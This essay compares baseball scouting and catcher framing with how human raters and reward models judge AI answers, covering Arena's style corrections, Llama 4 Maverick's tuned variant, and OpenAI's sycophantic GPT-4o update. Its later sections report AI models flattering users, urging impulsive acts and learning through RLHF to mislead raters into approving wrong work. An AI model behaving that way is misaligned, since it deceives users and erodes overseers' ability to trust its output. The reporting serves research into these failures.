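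Consistency alone doesn't prove that the catcher was responsible, since he may have worked with the same pitchers every year. A better test is whether his ratings stay similar when he changes clubs. Max Marchi, another analyst, used a regression that also adjusted for the umpire, the batter, the count and the type of pitch. His ratings correlated 0.82 from one season to the next for 53 catchers who stayed with their clubs and 0.67 for 14 who moved. Fast's method gave 0.61 for the same 14. So most of the effect seems to stay with a catcher when he moves, although 14 is a small sample.

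Fast's method could also understate a catcher's skill. Joe Mauer of the Minnesota Twins had caught half the pitches in the baseline Fast compared him with. If the Twins' other catchers were average, subtracting that baseline would have removed half of Mauer's real effect.

The weakest part of the study is the link from strikes to runs. Pitchers working with the best third of catchers struck out slightly more batters and walked slightly fewer, but these changes accounted for only about a third of the expected runs. Fast presumed the rest came from what happened when batters hit the ball, and said someone should check this.

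### The umpire as a judge

Fast then watched video of two of the best framers, Molina and Jonathan Lucroy, and three of the worst, Doumit, Jorge Posada and Jason Varitek. The good framers kept still. Varitek stabbed at low pitches, in one case moving his glove about two feet down and back up. Doumit kept his glove quiet but dropped his head to follow the ball into it on 11 of 12 pitches. On 31 of 32 borderline pitches that catchers received with an otherwise quiet body, the umpire called a ball if the catcher's head dropped and a strike if it didn't.

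That figure is less impressive than it looks because Fast had chosen catchers from the two extremes. Guessing "strike" for Molina and Lucroy and "ball" for Doumit and Posada, without considering head movement, would have been right 28 times out of 32. The evidence for head movement in particular comes from three pitches. Molina dropped his head twice and got a ball both times, and the one time Doumit kept his head still, he got a strike.

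Data on catchers' stances also suggest that umpires respond to how a catcher presents the ball. Many catchers now receive pitches with one knee on the ground, which helps them frame. From 2020 to 2024, umpires called strikes on 47% of the pitches at the edge of the zone when the catcher had a knee down and 45% when he didn't, according to the league's statistics site, Baseball Savant. Better framers may have adopted the stance sooner, so the two-point gap is only suggestive.

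In lens model terms, the catcher's movement is a cue that umpires use to judge where the ball went. It probably has some validity, because a catcher has to reach further for a pitch that misses its target. But once catchers learn that umpires rely on this cue, they can practise looking still, and their movement then depends more on their technique than on the pitch. Training a language model on people's ratings creates a similar problem.

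Molina's later career also showed that the outcome measures were incomplete. The Tampa Bay Rays signed him for 2012 at $1.5 million, when he was 37 and hitting poorly. Baseball Prospectus put him at 0.2 WARP for the season, a figure that left out framing, throwing and blocking. The Rays' manager, Joe Maddon, said on the radio that he had just seen an estimate, probably Marchi's, that Molina had saved 50 runs. Adding those runs would have tied him for 12th among all players in baseball. The estimate may be too high, because Molina started only 80 games and Fast had put him at 35 runs per 120 games. Still, anyone who had checked the Reds' scouts against a measure without framing would have concluded that they were right about Molina, because the scouts had left out framing too.

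### Framing after the 2026 challenge system

In 2026 Major League Baseball introduced the Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge System, which lets players challenge an umpire's call and have cameras decide. According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, only the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the umpire was right. The strike zone is as wide as home plate, and its top and bottom depend on the batter's measured height.

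Players won 5,686 of their 10,557 challenges in the first season, or 54%, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers won 59% of theirs, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. About 2.3 calls were overturned per game. Fast's figures imply roughly 150 called pitches per game for the two teams together, so the umpire's first call still stands more than 98% of the time. Many of those pitches aren't close, but teams can't risk challenging every close one. The Detroit manager, A. J. Hinch, told Sports Illustrated that catchers would stop yanking obvious balls back over the plate, but that framing was still "super important". He added that a well-framed pitch can mislead the other team about whether to challenge.

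The league scores framing and challenging separately. Baseball Savant's *ABS Metrics Documentation* gives the example of a pitch that had a 46% chance of being called a strike, based on its location. The umpire called it a ball, so the catcher lost 0.46 of a strike in framing. He challenged and won, which added a full strike to his challenge score, for a net gain of 0.54. Because the framing score uses only the umpire's first call, a catcher also keeps credit for a ball called a strike when the batter gets the call overturned. Framing scores for 2026 therefore overstate the runs that the best framers saved.

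Even so, catchers differ by more runs in framing than in challenging. In 2025, before the system began, Patrick Bailey saved 25 runs by framing and the worst catcher lost 13. In 2026, Tyler Stephenson lost nine and ranked 55th of 56 regular catchers, according to ESPN's *2026-27 MLB free agency, trade grades*. The best challenger among catchers, Jonah Heim, gained only 4.3 runs more than Baseball Savant expected from his opportunities. Clubs also continued to value framing. The fan site Metsmerized Online reports that Cleveland gave up a high draft pick and a leading pitching prospect to get Bailey from the Giants.

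Knowing where a pitch went and persuading an umpire about it appear to be different skills. FanGraphs' *Do Catchers Challenge Well Where They Frame Well?* (2026) concludes that they do not. Stephenson, a poor framer, won 68% of his challenges. Sports Info Solutions' *Bad Pitch Framers Lead in ABS Challenge Success* describes how he and Salvador Perez, also a poor framer, recovered some of their lost strikes through challenges. Some catchers can do both. Austin Wells of the Yankees was the best framer among the playoff teams' main catchers and also won 63% of his challenges (Porat-Gibsh, *The Baseball Playoffs are Here. Which Catchers Just Lost Their Secret Weapon?*, 2026).

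Porat-Gibsh gives the highest praise to J. T. Realmuto of the Phillies, an average framer who had won 63 of his 79 challenges. But Baseball Savant calculates that Realmuto challenged only 27% of the calls he could have overturned, and rates him the least valuable challenger of any catcher. Those figures imply that he let about 170 wrong calls stand. The league's formula for when to challenge explains why this was a mistake:

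needed confidence = 0.2 / (0.2 + runs at stake)

The 0.2 is the number of runs a team gives up by losing a challenge. With 0.3 runs at stake, a catcher should challenge if he is at least 40% sure the call was wrong. For an ordinary strike, worth 0.125 runs, he needs to be about 62% sure. Realmuto won 81% of his challenges over the full season, so he was probably waiting until he was almost certain. His success rate covers only the calls he chose to challenge, and a rater who skips the difficult comparisons can look very accurate for the same reason.

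### Silver's list and the scouting lists

In 2006 Nate Silver, then a writer for Baseball Prospectus, ranked the top 100 prospects using PECOTA, a forecasting system he had built. PECOTA worked mainly from players' statistics, adjusted for age, league and ballpark, and compared each player with similar players from the past. It did not use scouts' opinions. The natural comparison was *Baseball America*'s top 100, whose compilers relied heavily on scouts but could also look at statistics.

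A year later, Silver wrote in Baseball Prospectus that the scouting-based lists had done "a little bit better overall", especially on pitchers. PECOTA and *Baseball America* each had six pitchers in their top ten who were missing from the other's. Silver compared these pitchers in pairs, preferring PECOTA's in two pairs and *Baseball America*'s in two, and found the other two pairs too close to call. *Baseball America* was clearly better on the pitchers ranked 11th to 20th, whom PECOTA did not distinguish well from one another. It had also ranked the best pitchers higher relative to hitters. For instance, Matt Cain was tenth on its overall list and 33rd on PECOTA's.

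Silver warned that one year was too short to judge prospects, and he returned to the lists in his book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). Through 2011, PECOTA's 100 players had produced 546 wins for their major-league teams, and the 100 on the scouts' list, from *Baseball America*, had produced 630, about 15% more. PECOTA did have some notable successes, such as ranking Dustin Pedroia, a small second baseman, fourth in 2006, as Baseball Prospectus later recalled. Pedroia was his league's Most Valuable Player in 2008.

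The margin of 84 wins comes from a single year's lists. It is less than one win per player over six seasons, and two or three stars could account for all of it. It is decent evidence that scouts added something, but not a reliable measure of how much.

Silver had expected the scouting lists to do better, because their compilers could use everything in PECOTA and other information too. PECOTA rated the pitcher Kevin Slowey slightly above Homer Bailey. Silver disagreed, and thought PECOTA would have rated Bailey higher if he could have given it their fastball speeds. Two minor-league pitchers can have the same statistics for different reasons. One may overpower batters, while the other gets by on control against hitters who aren't good enough to punish a mediocre fastball. The second pitcher is more likely to fail in the majors, and a scout can often tell the two apart.

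More information helps only if people don't misuse it. Silver thought scouts still overrated hard throwers who didn't make batters miss, and former football players who had yet to turn their athletic ability into results. People also find it hard to combine many statistics in their heads. PECOTA forecast a better batting line for the outfielder Delmon Young than for the shortstop Reid Brignac, but the two lines were worth about the same after adjusting for position. Silver said Young's forecast still "feels bigger", and nearly every prospect list ranked Young higher. Formulas do this arithmetic well, so it makes sense for scouts to supply the observations and a formula to weigh them.

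### How clubs improved their scouting reports

Clubs moved towards that arrangement after the 1990s, and The Ringer describes several of the changes. One was to ask scouts about things they had been leaving out. When Keith Law worked for Toronto, he pushed for scouts to grade plate discipline, a hitter's ability to leave bad pitches alone. The standard five tools don't include it, and none of the Reds' scouts had praised Travis Hafner's patience. Law thought scouts might never consider it unless the club asked. Some clubs also split the grade for a pitcher's command into one for his fastball and one for his other pitches.

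Clubs also began to correct for each scout's use of the scale. Sig Mejdal, who worked for the Cardinals and Astros before joining the Orioles, called this a straightforward exercise. For example, one scout's grades might average 48 with a standard deviation of 3, and another's might average 52 with a standard deviation of 6. If the first scout gives a player 54 and the second gives a different player 58, those grades are two standard deviations and one standard deviation above the scouts' respective averages. On a common scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, they become 60 and 55, so the first player now ranks higher. The correction assumes that both scouts see equally good players, so it would make the grades too low for a scout sent to an unusually strong region.

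The scout's report keeps its original grade, and the club's projection uses the adjusted one. Some clubs prefer to keep urging scouts to use the whole scale. Mejdal said people he knew at other clubs all adjusted the overall grade in some way, for example by weighting the tools differently for each position. Some also gave extra weight to a scout who specialised in hitters or pitchers.

A single grade can also hide how uncertain the scout is. Kiley McDaniel, who had worked for four clubs, described two hitters who both grade 40 for hitting: a polished one with no chance of becoming an average major leaguer, and a raw one with a 10% chance of becoming better than average. Clubs that ask for a range of probabilities can tell them apart. The difference matters because a club loses little when a prospect fails, since it can leave him in the minors, but may gain a great deal when one succeeds.

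Clubs would benefit from knowing which scouts to trust on which tools, but they have found that hard to measure. McDaniel said it took at least four or five years to grade a scout's reports on players in the low minors. By then the scout might have signed several new contracts, been promoted or lost his job, and his skill and biases might have changed. An injury can also ruin the career of a player the scout had judged correctly. Mejdal said that executives mostly relied on their own intuition about which scouts were good at what.

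### Keeping scouts or cutting them

Mejdal, one of the game's best-known statistical analysts, told The Ringer that scouts "add tremendous predictive ability" even after a club has got all it can from the statistics, but he gave no figures. Law thought scouts added less than they used to, because radar now recorded the speed and spin they had once estimated. He thought scouts were most useful for choosing between players with similar data, sometimes for reasons they couldn't put into words. Such hunches would show up in C in the lens model equation.

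The Houston Astros, one of Mejdal's former clubs, cut their full-time scouts from 52 to 18 between 2016 and 2019. They closed the department that scouted professional players and used analysts and high-speed video instead. They also encouraged the remaining scouts to leave their radar guns at home, since the readings duplicated data the club already had. Most clubs added scouts, and by 2019 the average club employed 32% more than a decade earlier. The Astros won a lot of games in those years, but they had also changed how they trained players, so we can't tell from their record whether cutting scouts helped.

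By the winter of 2024–25, cuts had spread. Baseball America surveyed 27 scouts and found that 18 had little confidence in the future of their profession. At least three clubs in large markets had recently cut back on cross-checkers. Yet 22 scouts thought their own club valued their reports at least a reasonable amount. Several suspected that their main job was now to supply inputs for a model. "They want the grades for the model, not the words," one said. Ignoring the words would waste useful information if they carry as much of it as Danovitch's classifier results suggest.

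Scouts in the survey also named the clubs that were friendliest to scouts and the clubs that were best at identifying talent. The Dodgers led both lists, with 21 of 26 votes for friendliness and 20 of 24 for identifying talent. Ten of 26 scouts put the Astros among the least friendly clubs, and nobody put them among the best at finding talent. Scouts have an interest in believing that clubs which value scouts do better, but they weren't only voting for friendly clubs. The Orioles got seven votes for identifying talent, although 12 scouts called them unfriendly. One respondent said it was hard to credit clubs accurately for finding talent, because so much depends on how well they develop the players afterwards.

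## Length, layout and confident tone in answer comparisons

Some baseball clubs adjust each scout's grades for his habits before putting them into a projection. Arena, the public ranking of AI models, similarly adjusts its visitors' votes for their habits. The best documented habit is that visitors tend to pick the longer answer.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched the site in 2023. It was called LMArena for a time and took its present name in January 2026. Visitors can pick an answer, declare a tie or vote "both bad", and the site reveals which models wrote the answers only after they vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the ranking.

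Arena fits a formula called the Bradley-Terry model to the votes. The same formula links a reward model's scores to people's choices, but here each score, written β, is the strength of a whole AI model. Arena's software looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. It can rank two models that have never been compared directly, because if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the fit puts A above C.

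On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Leading models are much closer together. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, released with the site's ranking software, gives an example based on votes from 2025. The top model scored 1,124 and the tenth 1,061, so the top model would beat the tenth only about 59% of the time. When gaps are this small, a slight preference that many voters share can change the order.

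### Style control

In August 2024 the research group that then ran the site tried to separate the voters' taste in presentation from the models' strength. The method in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four features of the answers to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁·length + γ₂·headings + γ₃·lists + γ₄·bold)

Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values. Length is measured in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. For answers of 500 and 520 tokens, the length feature is 20/1,020, or 0.02. For answers of 20 and 40 tokens, it is 20/60, or 0.33. This matches the impression that the second pair differs much more in length. LMSYS then rescaled the features so that their coefficients, the γs, could be compared. Each γ is a cue weight for the voters as a group.

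Every model already has its own β, so the γs depend on how results vary within each match-up. If A beats B more often when A's answer is unusually long, the coefficient for length goes up.

| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and layout | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Layout only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

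Length has the largest effect. If one unit is one standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the time against one from an equally strong model. That advantage equals about 43 points, roughly two-thirds of the gap between first and tenth place in the 2025 example. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when length is added to the formula. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so most of the voters' apparent preference for lists was a preference for length, or for something that comes with it.

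The correction moved some models a long way in the overall ranking:

| Model | Uncorrected rank | Length only | Layout only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Models can share a rank when their scores are too close to separate. Claude 3 Opus gained more from the correction for layout than from the one for length, even though length has the larger coefficient. The size of a model's correction depends on the coefficient and on how much the length or layout of its answers differs from that of other models' answers, and Claude 3 Opus probably used unusually plain formatting. A version of GPT-4o stayed in first place under every correction.

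Scale AI, which supplies training data, found similar habits among users of its chat application. The application occasionally shows users a second answer from a rival model and asks which they prefer. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. These figures include differences in quality between models that write long answers and models that write short ones, so they overstate the effect of length alone. After Scale AI corrected for length, formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

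Surprisingly, users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Slow models may also have given better answers in ways the formula missed. But the "thinking" versions of Claude, which reason at length before answering, beat the ordinary versions only on difficult requests, which were a small share of the total. Correcting for loading time alone lowered the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh place.

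### Cheerful answers

By April 2025 the answers on the site had become noticeably more emotional. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes using an AI model to label the tone of each answer, then adding tone and the number of emojis to the formula. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029, a neutral one −0.026 and a negative one −0.043. The coefficient for emojis was −0.004, so they made almost no difference once the formula included tone and length.

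In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to some visitors who asked for abuse, with requests such as "Roast me", and liked the models that obliged.

It is hard to tell from these votes how much people dislike a negative tone. LMArena's example of a negative answer is a reply to a riddle about Sally, who has three brothers, each with two sisters. The reply scolds the user for mentioning that Sally is a girl, then concludes that she has seven sisters, when she has one. A voter who rejected this reply for its wrong answer would still have added to the measured penalty for negative tone.

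### Llama 4 Maverick

That same month, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Meta's announcement credited a different "experimental chat version" with a score of 1417 on LMArena. LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and published more than 2,000 of its battles. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reprinted both companies' statements on his blog.

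The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that those battles contained consistently longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena then added the public version, which entered in 32nd place, according to a social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta had labelled the other version experimental, and heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site's rules did not specifically forbid customised models.

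The gap between the two versions suggests that style mattered, but it doesn't measure the effect, because Meta's tuning for conversation may also have improved the substance of the answers. LMArena's corrections for style and tone lowered the experimental version's rank, which is better evidence that style played some part. Without any correction, it still ranked ninth in the votes used for LMArena's 2025 example, which run to late July. So the publicity in April had not put voters off such answers, perhaps because they couldn't see which model had written them.

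The site tightened its rules afterwards. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, a company that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ. Companies can still test several unreleased variants in private and choose among them. A company that releases the variant with the most votes is selecting for whatever voters like, including length, even if it never trains on the votes. Some of the winner's lead will also be luck, so Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release.

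### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content using votes on ordinary answers. They can do so better by writing two versions of an answer that differ mainly in one feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for length, list layout, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user.

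The researchers had a language model rewrite an answer to increase one feature, then rewrite the result to take the feature out again. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that any quirks introduced by rewriting would affect both sides. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. They then ran the same pairs through four reward models and three AI judges.

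People were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of a given feature, while the reward models were more likely to choose it. Averaged over the five features, the correlations were −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. Across all the features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they conflicted on more than half.

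Lists were the exception. The models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, so people must have preferred lists in most cases too.

The reward models were trained on human choices, yet they rewarded things people don't like. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one answer in a pair used jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. In ordinary answers, jargon may come with real expertise, and a reward model that can't easily detect expertise can learn to reward jargon instead. When the experiment added jargon and left the rest of the answer much the same, people liked it less than they had in the training data, but the reward models had learned the association and still rewarded it.

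The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of human raters. Unlike Arena voters, the raters had to write a reason for each choice, which may have made them less likely to go by a quick impression. The rewriting also sometimes changed the content. In the published example for length, the short answer says that exercise is good for the heart and muscles and relieves stress. The long one adds jogging, cycling, a recommended 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol. It is wordy, but some of the added detail is useful.

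In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had raters compare answers with deliberate faults. Answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. This is worrying because a reader can usually tolerate a clumsy sentence but may act on a false statement. The raters may have missed the factual errors rather than knowingly forgiven them, since such errors are harder to notice than an answer's length.

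AI judges have this problem too. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and ability to follow instructions. Replacing human raters with AI judges may therefore lose the mild dislike of padding and jargon that people showed, without improving accuracy.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) tested reward models without the easiest cues. Researchers from ByteDance and the research group M-A-P collected 1,800 pairs of creative texts, removed answers with grammatical or factual faults, and screened out pairs with large differences in length. Trained annotators had scored one text in each pair as more creative. Four standard reward models picked that text only 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

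Two of these models have almost identical English scores in every genre, which looks like a copying mistake, but leaving one set out raises the average only to about 54%. The three reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing did better, scoring 56.8%, 62.5% and 81.8% in English. Nobody should expect a perfect score, because taste in writing varies and only two of three annotators had to agree on a pair. Still, the standard models' results suggest that much of their apparent skill elsewhere comes from detecting errors and noticing length.

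### Confidence and citations

A confident tone can make errors harder to notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had language models answer in more and less assertive styles, then compared the errors found by crowdworkers with those found by more careful expert annotators. The crowdworkers tended to miss factual errors in assertive answers. This is more serious than liking an assertive style, because it distorts raters' judgments of accuracy. Asking them to score accuracy separately from overall quality would not solve the problem, since the accuracy scores would still favour confident answers.

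Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found something similar for length in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. People read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the standard explanations. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence, people's estimates came closer to the models' real accuracy, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

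That result is encouraging because it means people respond sensibly to expressions of doubt when the doubt is informative, as when "I'm not sure" appears mainly in answers that are likely to be wrong. But raters may still vote for answers that express no doubt over answers where the doubt is warranted, so a developer who trains on votes has a reason to remove phrases that help users judge an answer.

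Citations should be better evidence than tone because readers can check them. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from models that search the web. Voters preferred answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't support the claims. Checked sources were the useful cue in the lens model example, but these voters seem to have relied largely on the number of citations, which they could see at a glance and which a model can increase without finding better evidence.

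If raters lack time to open the links, asking them to pay more attention to citations could make their judgments worse, because they would give more weight to the number of citations. Showing them the relevant passage beside each claim would let them check whether the source supports it.

### How training can spoil a cue

Favouring long answers may be sensible at first, since length is a valid cue if models write more only when they have more to say. Training on raters' choices can break this link between length and content, much as a still glove can become less informative to an umpire once catchers practise holding it still.

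Suppose that an answer's length is the sum of useful content and padding, which vary independently. Useful content has a standard deviation of 100 words and padding one of 50, so length correlates 0.89 with useful content, since 100/√(100² + 50²) = 0.89. A developer then trains the model to please people who like long answers. Padding is easier to add than useful content, which requires the model to know more. If training raises the standard deviation of padding to 200 words and leaves useful content alone, the correlation drops to 100/√(100² + 200²), or 0.45, and raters who judge as they did before are relying on a cue that is half as valid.

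Padding can also mislead raters without changing the correlation between length and content. If a model adds the same 200 words to every answer, a developer who checked only that model's answers would still find that the longer ones contain more information. But raters who compare them with answers from a model that doesn't pad will favour the padded answers by the same amount every time, whether or not those answers contain more.

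In *A Long Way to Go*, an early study of RLHF, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained models on three sets of preference data and found that much of the rise in reward came from longer answers. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, they reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF had made over the starting model. However, they measured improvement with an AI judge instead of human raters, and such judges favor longer answers, so the result may reflect the judge's bias as much as the effects of training.

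Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared people's judgments with a firmer outcome in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave raters three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's work was correct. Some raters judged answers to questions about long passages, and others judged computer programs. The researchers knew which answers were right and could test the programs, so they could count the raters' mistakes before and after the model went through RLHF.

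After RLHF, raters approved more of the model's work, but the model was no better at the tasks. The share of wrong work that raters accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 points for the programs. A developer who looked only at approval would have concluded that the model had improved. The time limits probably made the raters' task harder, but commercial raters and ordinary users also work quickly, so the finding is still relevant to them.

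The study also shows why anyone who relies on raters to check a model needs to measure the raters' accuracy again after training the model on their approval. Their error rate on the original model's work would have been a poor guide to their error rate on the trained model's work, even though the task was the same.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair the reward models by creating extra training pairs in which a plain answer was preferred to one with an added feature. On average, this cut the models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. For lists, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models' preference for lists had already matched people's and the new training made it too weak.

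### When style is part of the quality

The result for lists supports the main objection to style control, which is that good presentation helps readers. Someone following a recipe or comparing three phone contracts may be better off with a list than with a dense paragraph of the same facts. Length can help too. LMSYS gives the example of a model that writes out its reasoning, which makes the answer longer and can make it more accurate.

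A model might beat its rival 60% of the time because it shows its working and so makes fewer mistakes. If its answers are also one unit longer, style control with a length coefficient of 0.249 would cut its expected win rate against an equally long answer to about 54%. The formula contains no measure of correctness, so it can't be used to determine whether those six points came from voters' bias or from better answers. LMSYS acknowledges this, and said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials.

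Even a perfect trial of that kind could show only that adding headings causes people to vote for an answer, not whether the headings are useful. To learn that, researchers would have to measure something that happens after the vote, such as whether readers find the right figure or how long they take to find it. Extra votes are deserved when a list helps readers work faster, but not when padding makes them more confident in a wrong answer.

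Which ranking is better depends on how it will be used. The uncorrected ranking is a reasonable guide to which answers people will pick, which may be all that a company making a casual chatbot wants to know. The corrected ranking is probably more useful for choosing a model for research or coding, though it may be unfair to models that write at length for good reasons. A model that does well in both is a safer choice than one whose position depends on the correction.

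According to Arena, its text, vision, search and document rankings are each published with and without style control. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 Arena made the version without style control the default for search, after noticing that style affected search votes differently. In May 2026 it used the same technique to correct two new biases, which appeared when it began inserting comparisons into ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when an earlier part of the conversation came from the same company. These corrections are easier to defend than the one for length, since being on the left can't make an answer more useful.

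In June 2026, Arena also launched a ranking of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, based on signals other than votes, such as whether users download the resulting files, ask for another attempt or express disapproval. These signals are closer to outcomes than votes are, but they can also mislead. Until September 2026, the ranking's steerability score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user pointed it out. A model that made many mistakes therefore had many chances to score, while one that got everything right the first time earned no credit. Arena now scores every turn it can judge, including those where the user had nothing to correct.

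## User approval and testers' unease in the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI later wrote that the new version had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company withdrew it within days. Users had liked it in a trial before the release, but some of OpenAI's testers had been uneasy.

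### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI explained the episode twice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short notice from late April, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, describes the training and the tests.

In the last stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The weight on each signal shapes how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

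OpenAI has not published the weights, but a hypothetical example can show how two changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together. The main signal might score a flattering answer one point below a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it two points above.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on thumbs | Flattering answer's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
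| 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 |

If two changes each move 0.15 of the weight, the frank answer still scores higher after either change alone. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, and training then pushes the model towards flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI ran the new version on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. It then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between paired answers and usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI already discouraged it in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave.

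The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-ups, so good thumbs-up results showed mainly that the training had worked. Meta's chatbot, similarly trained to earn hearts, received more of them while becoming less helpful.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough complaints and internal data to change the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

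### What the testers noticed

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new version before release, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. By OpenAI's account, none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' impressions and released the update.

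Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times, give the testers more credit in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Of the handful of candidates in the A/B test, users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back daily when using it. A member of the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

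The two accounts suggest different mistakes. A vague feeling that something is off gives managers little to act on, since any change of style might cause it. If the team had named the fault, someone could have written a few dozen bad business plans, asked both versions about them and counted how often each version praised them. Users did something similar after the release, when one asked HH about a "soggy cereal cafe" and it replied that the idea had potential.

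On either account, informal judgment picked up a fault that the measurements missed, whereas with catcher framing, measurement revealed a skill that scouts had undervalued. The testers had probably noticed a cue that none of the tests recorded. Sycophancy is hard to see in a single answer, because a business idea may deserve an encouraging reply, but it becomes obvious when the model praises every idea. A user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down is judging one reply, while a tester who has spent days with several versions can notice the pattern.

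Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was still working on a test for sycophancy when it released HH, although Anthropic, a rival company, had built one in 2022. With such a test, OpenAI might well have got results that matched its testers' judgment, so the episode doesn't show that it should trust its testers over its data in general.

### Whether raters reward agreement

OpenAI had reason to expect that user feedback would favour agreement. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues used a language model to label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by much, at most from 50% to about 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently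 among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthful answers also had an advantage.

The researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. When a user stated a misconception, the reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also preferred the explained correction overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each false answer as the most appealing of 4,096 attempts.

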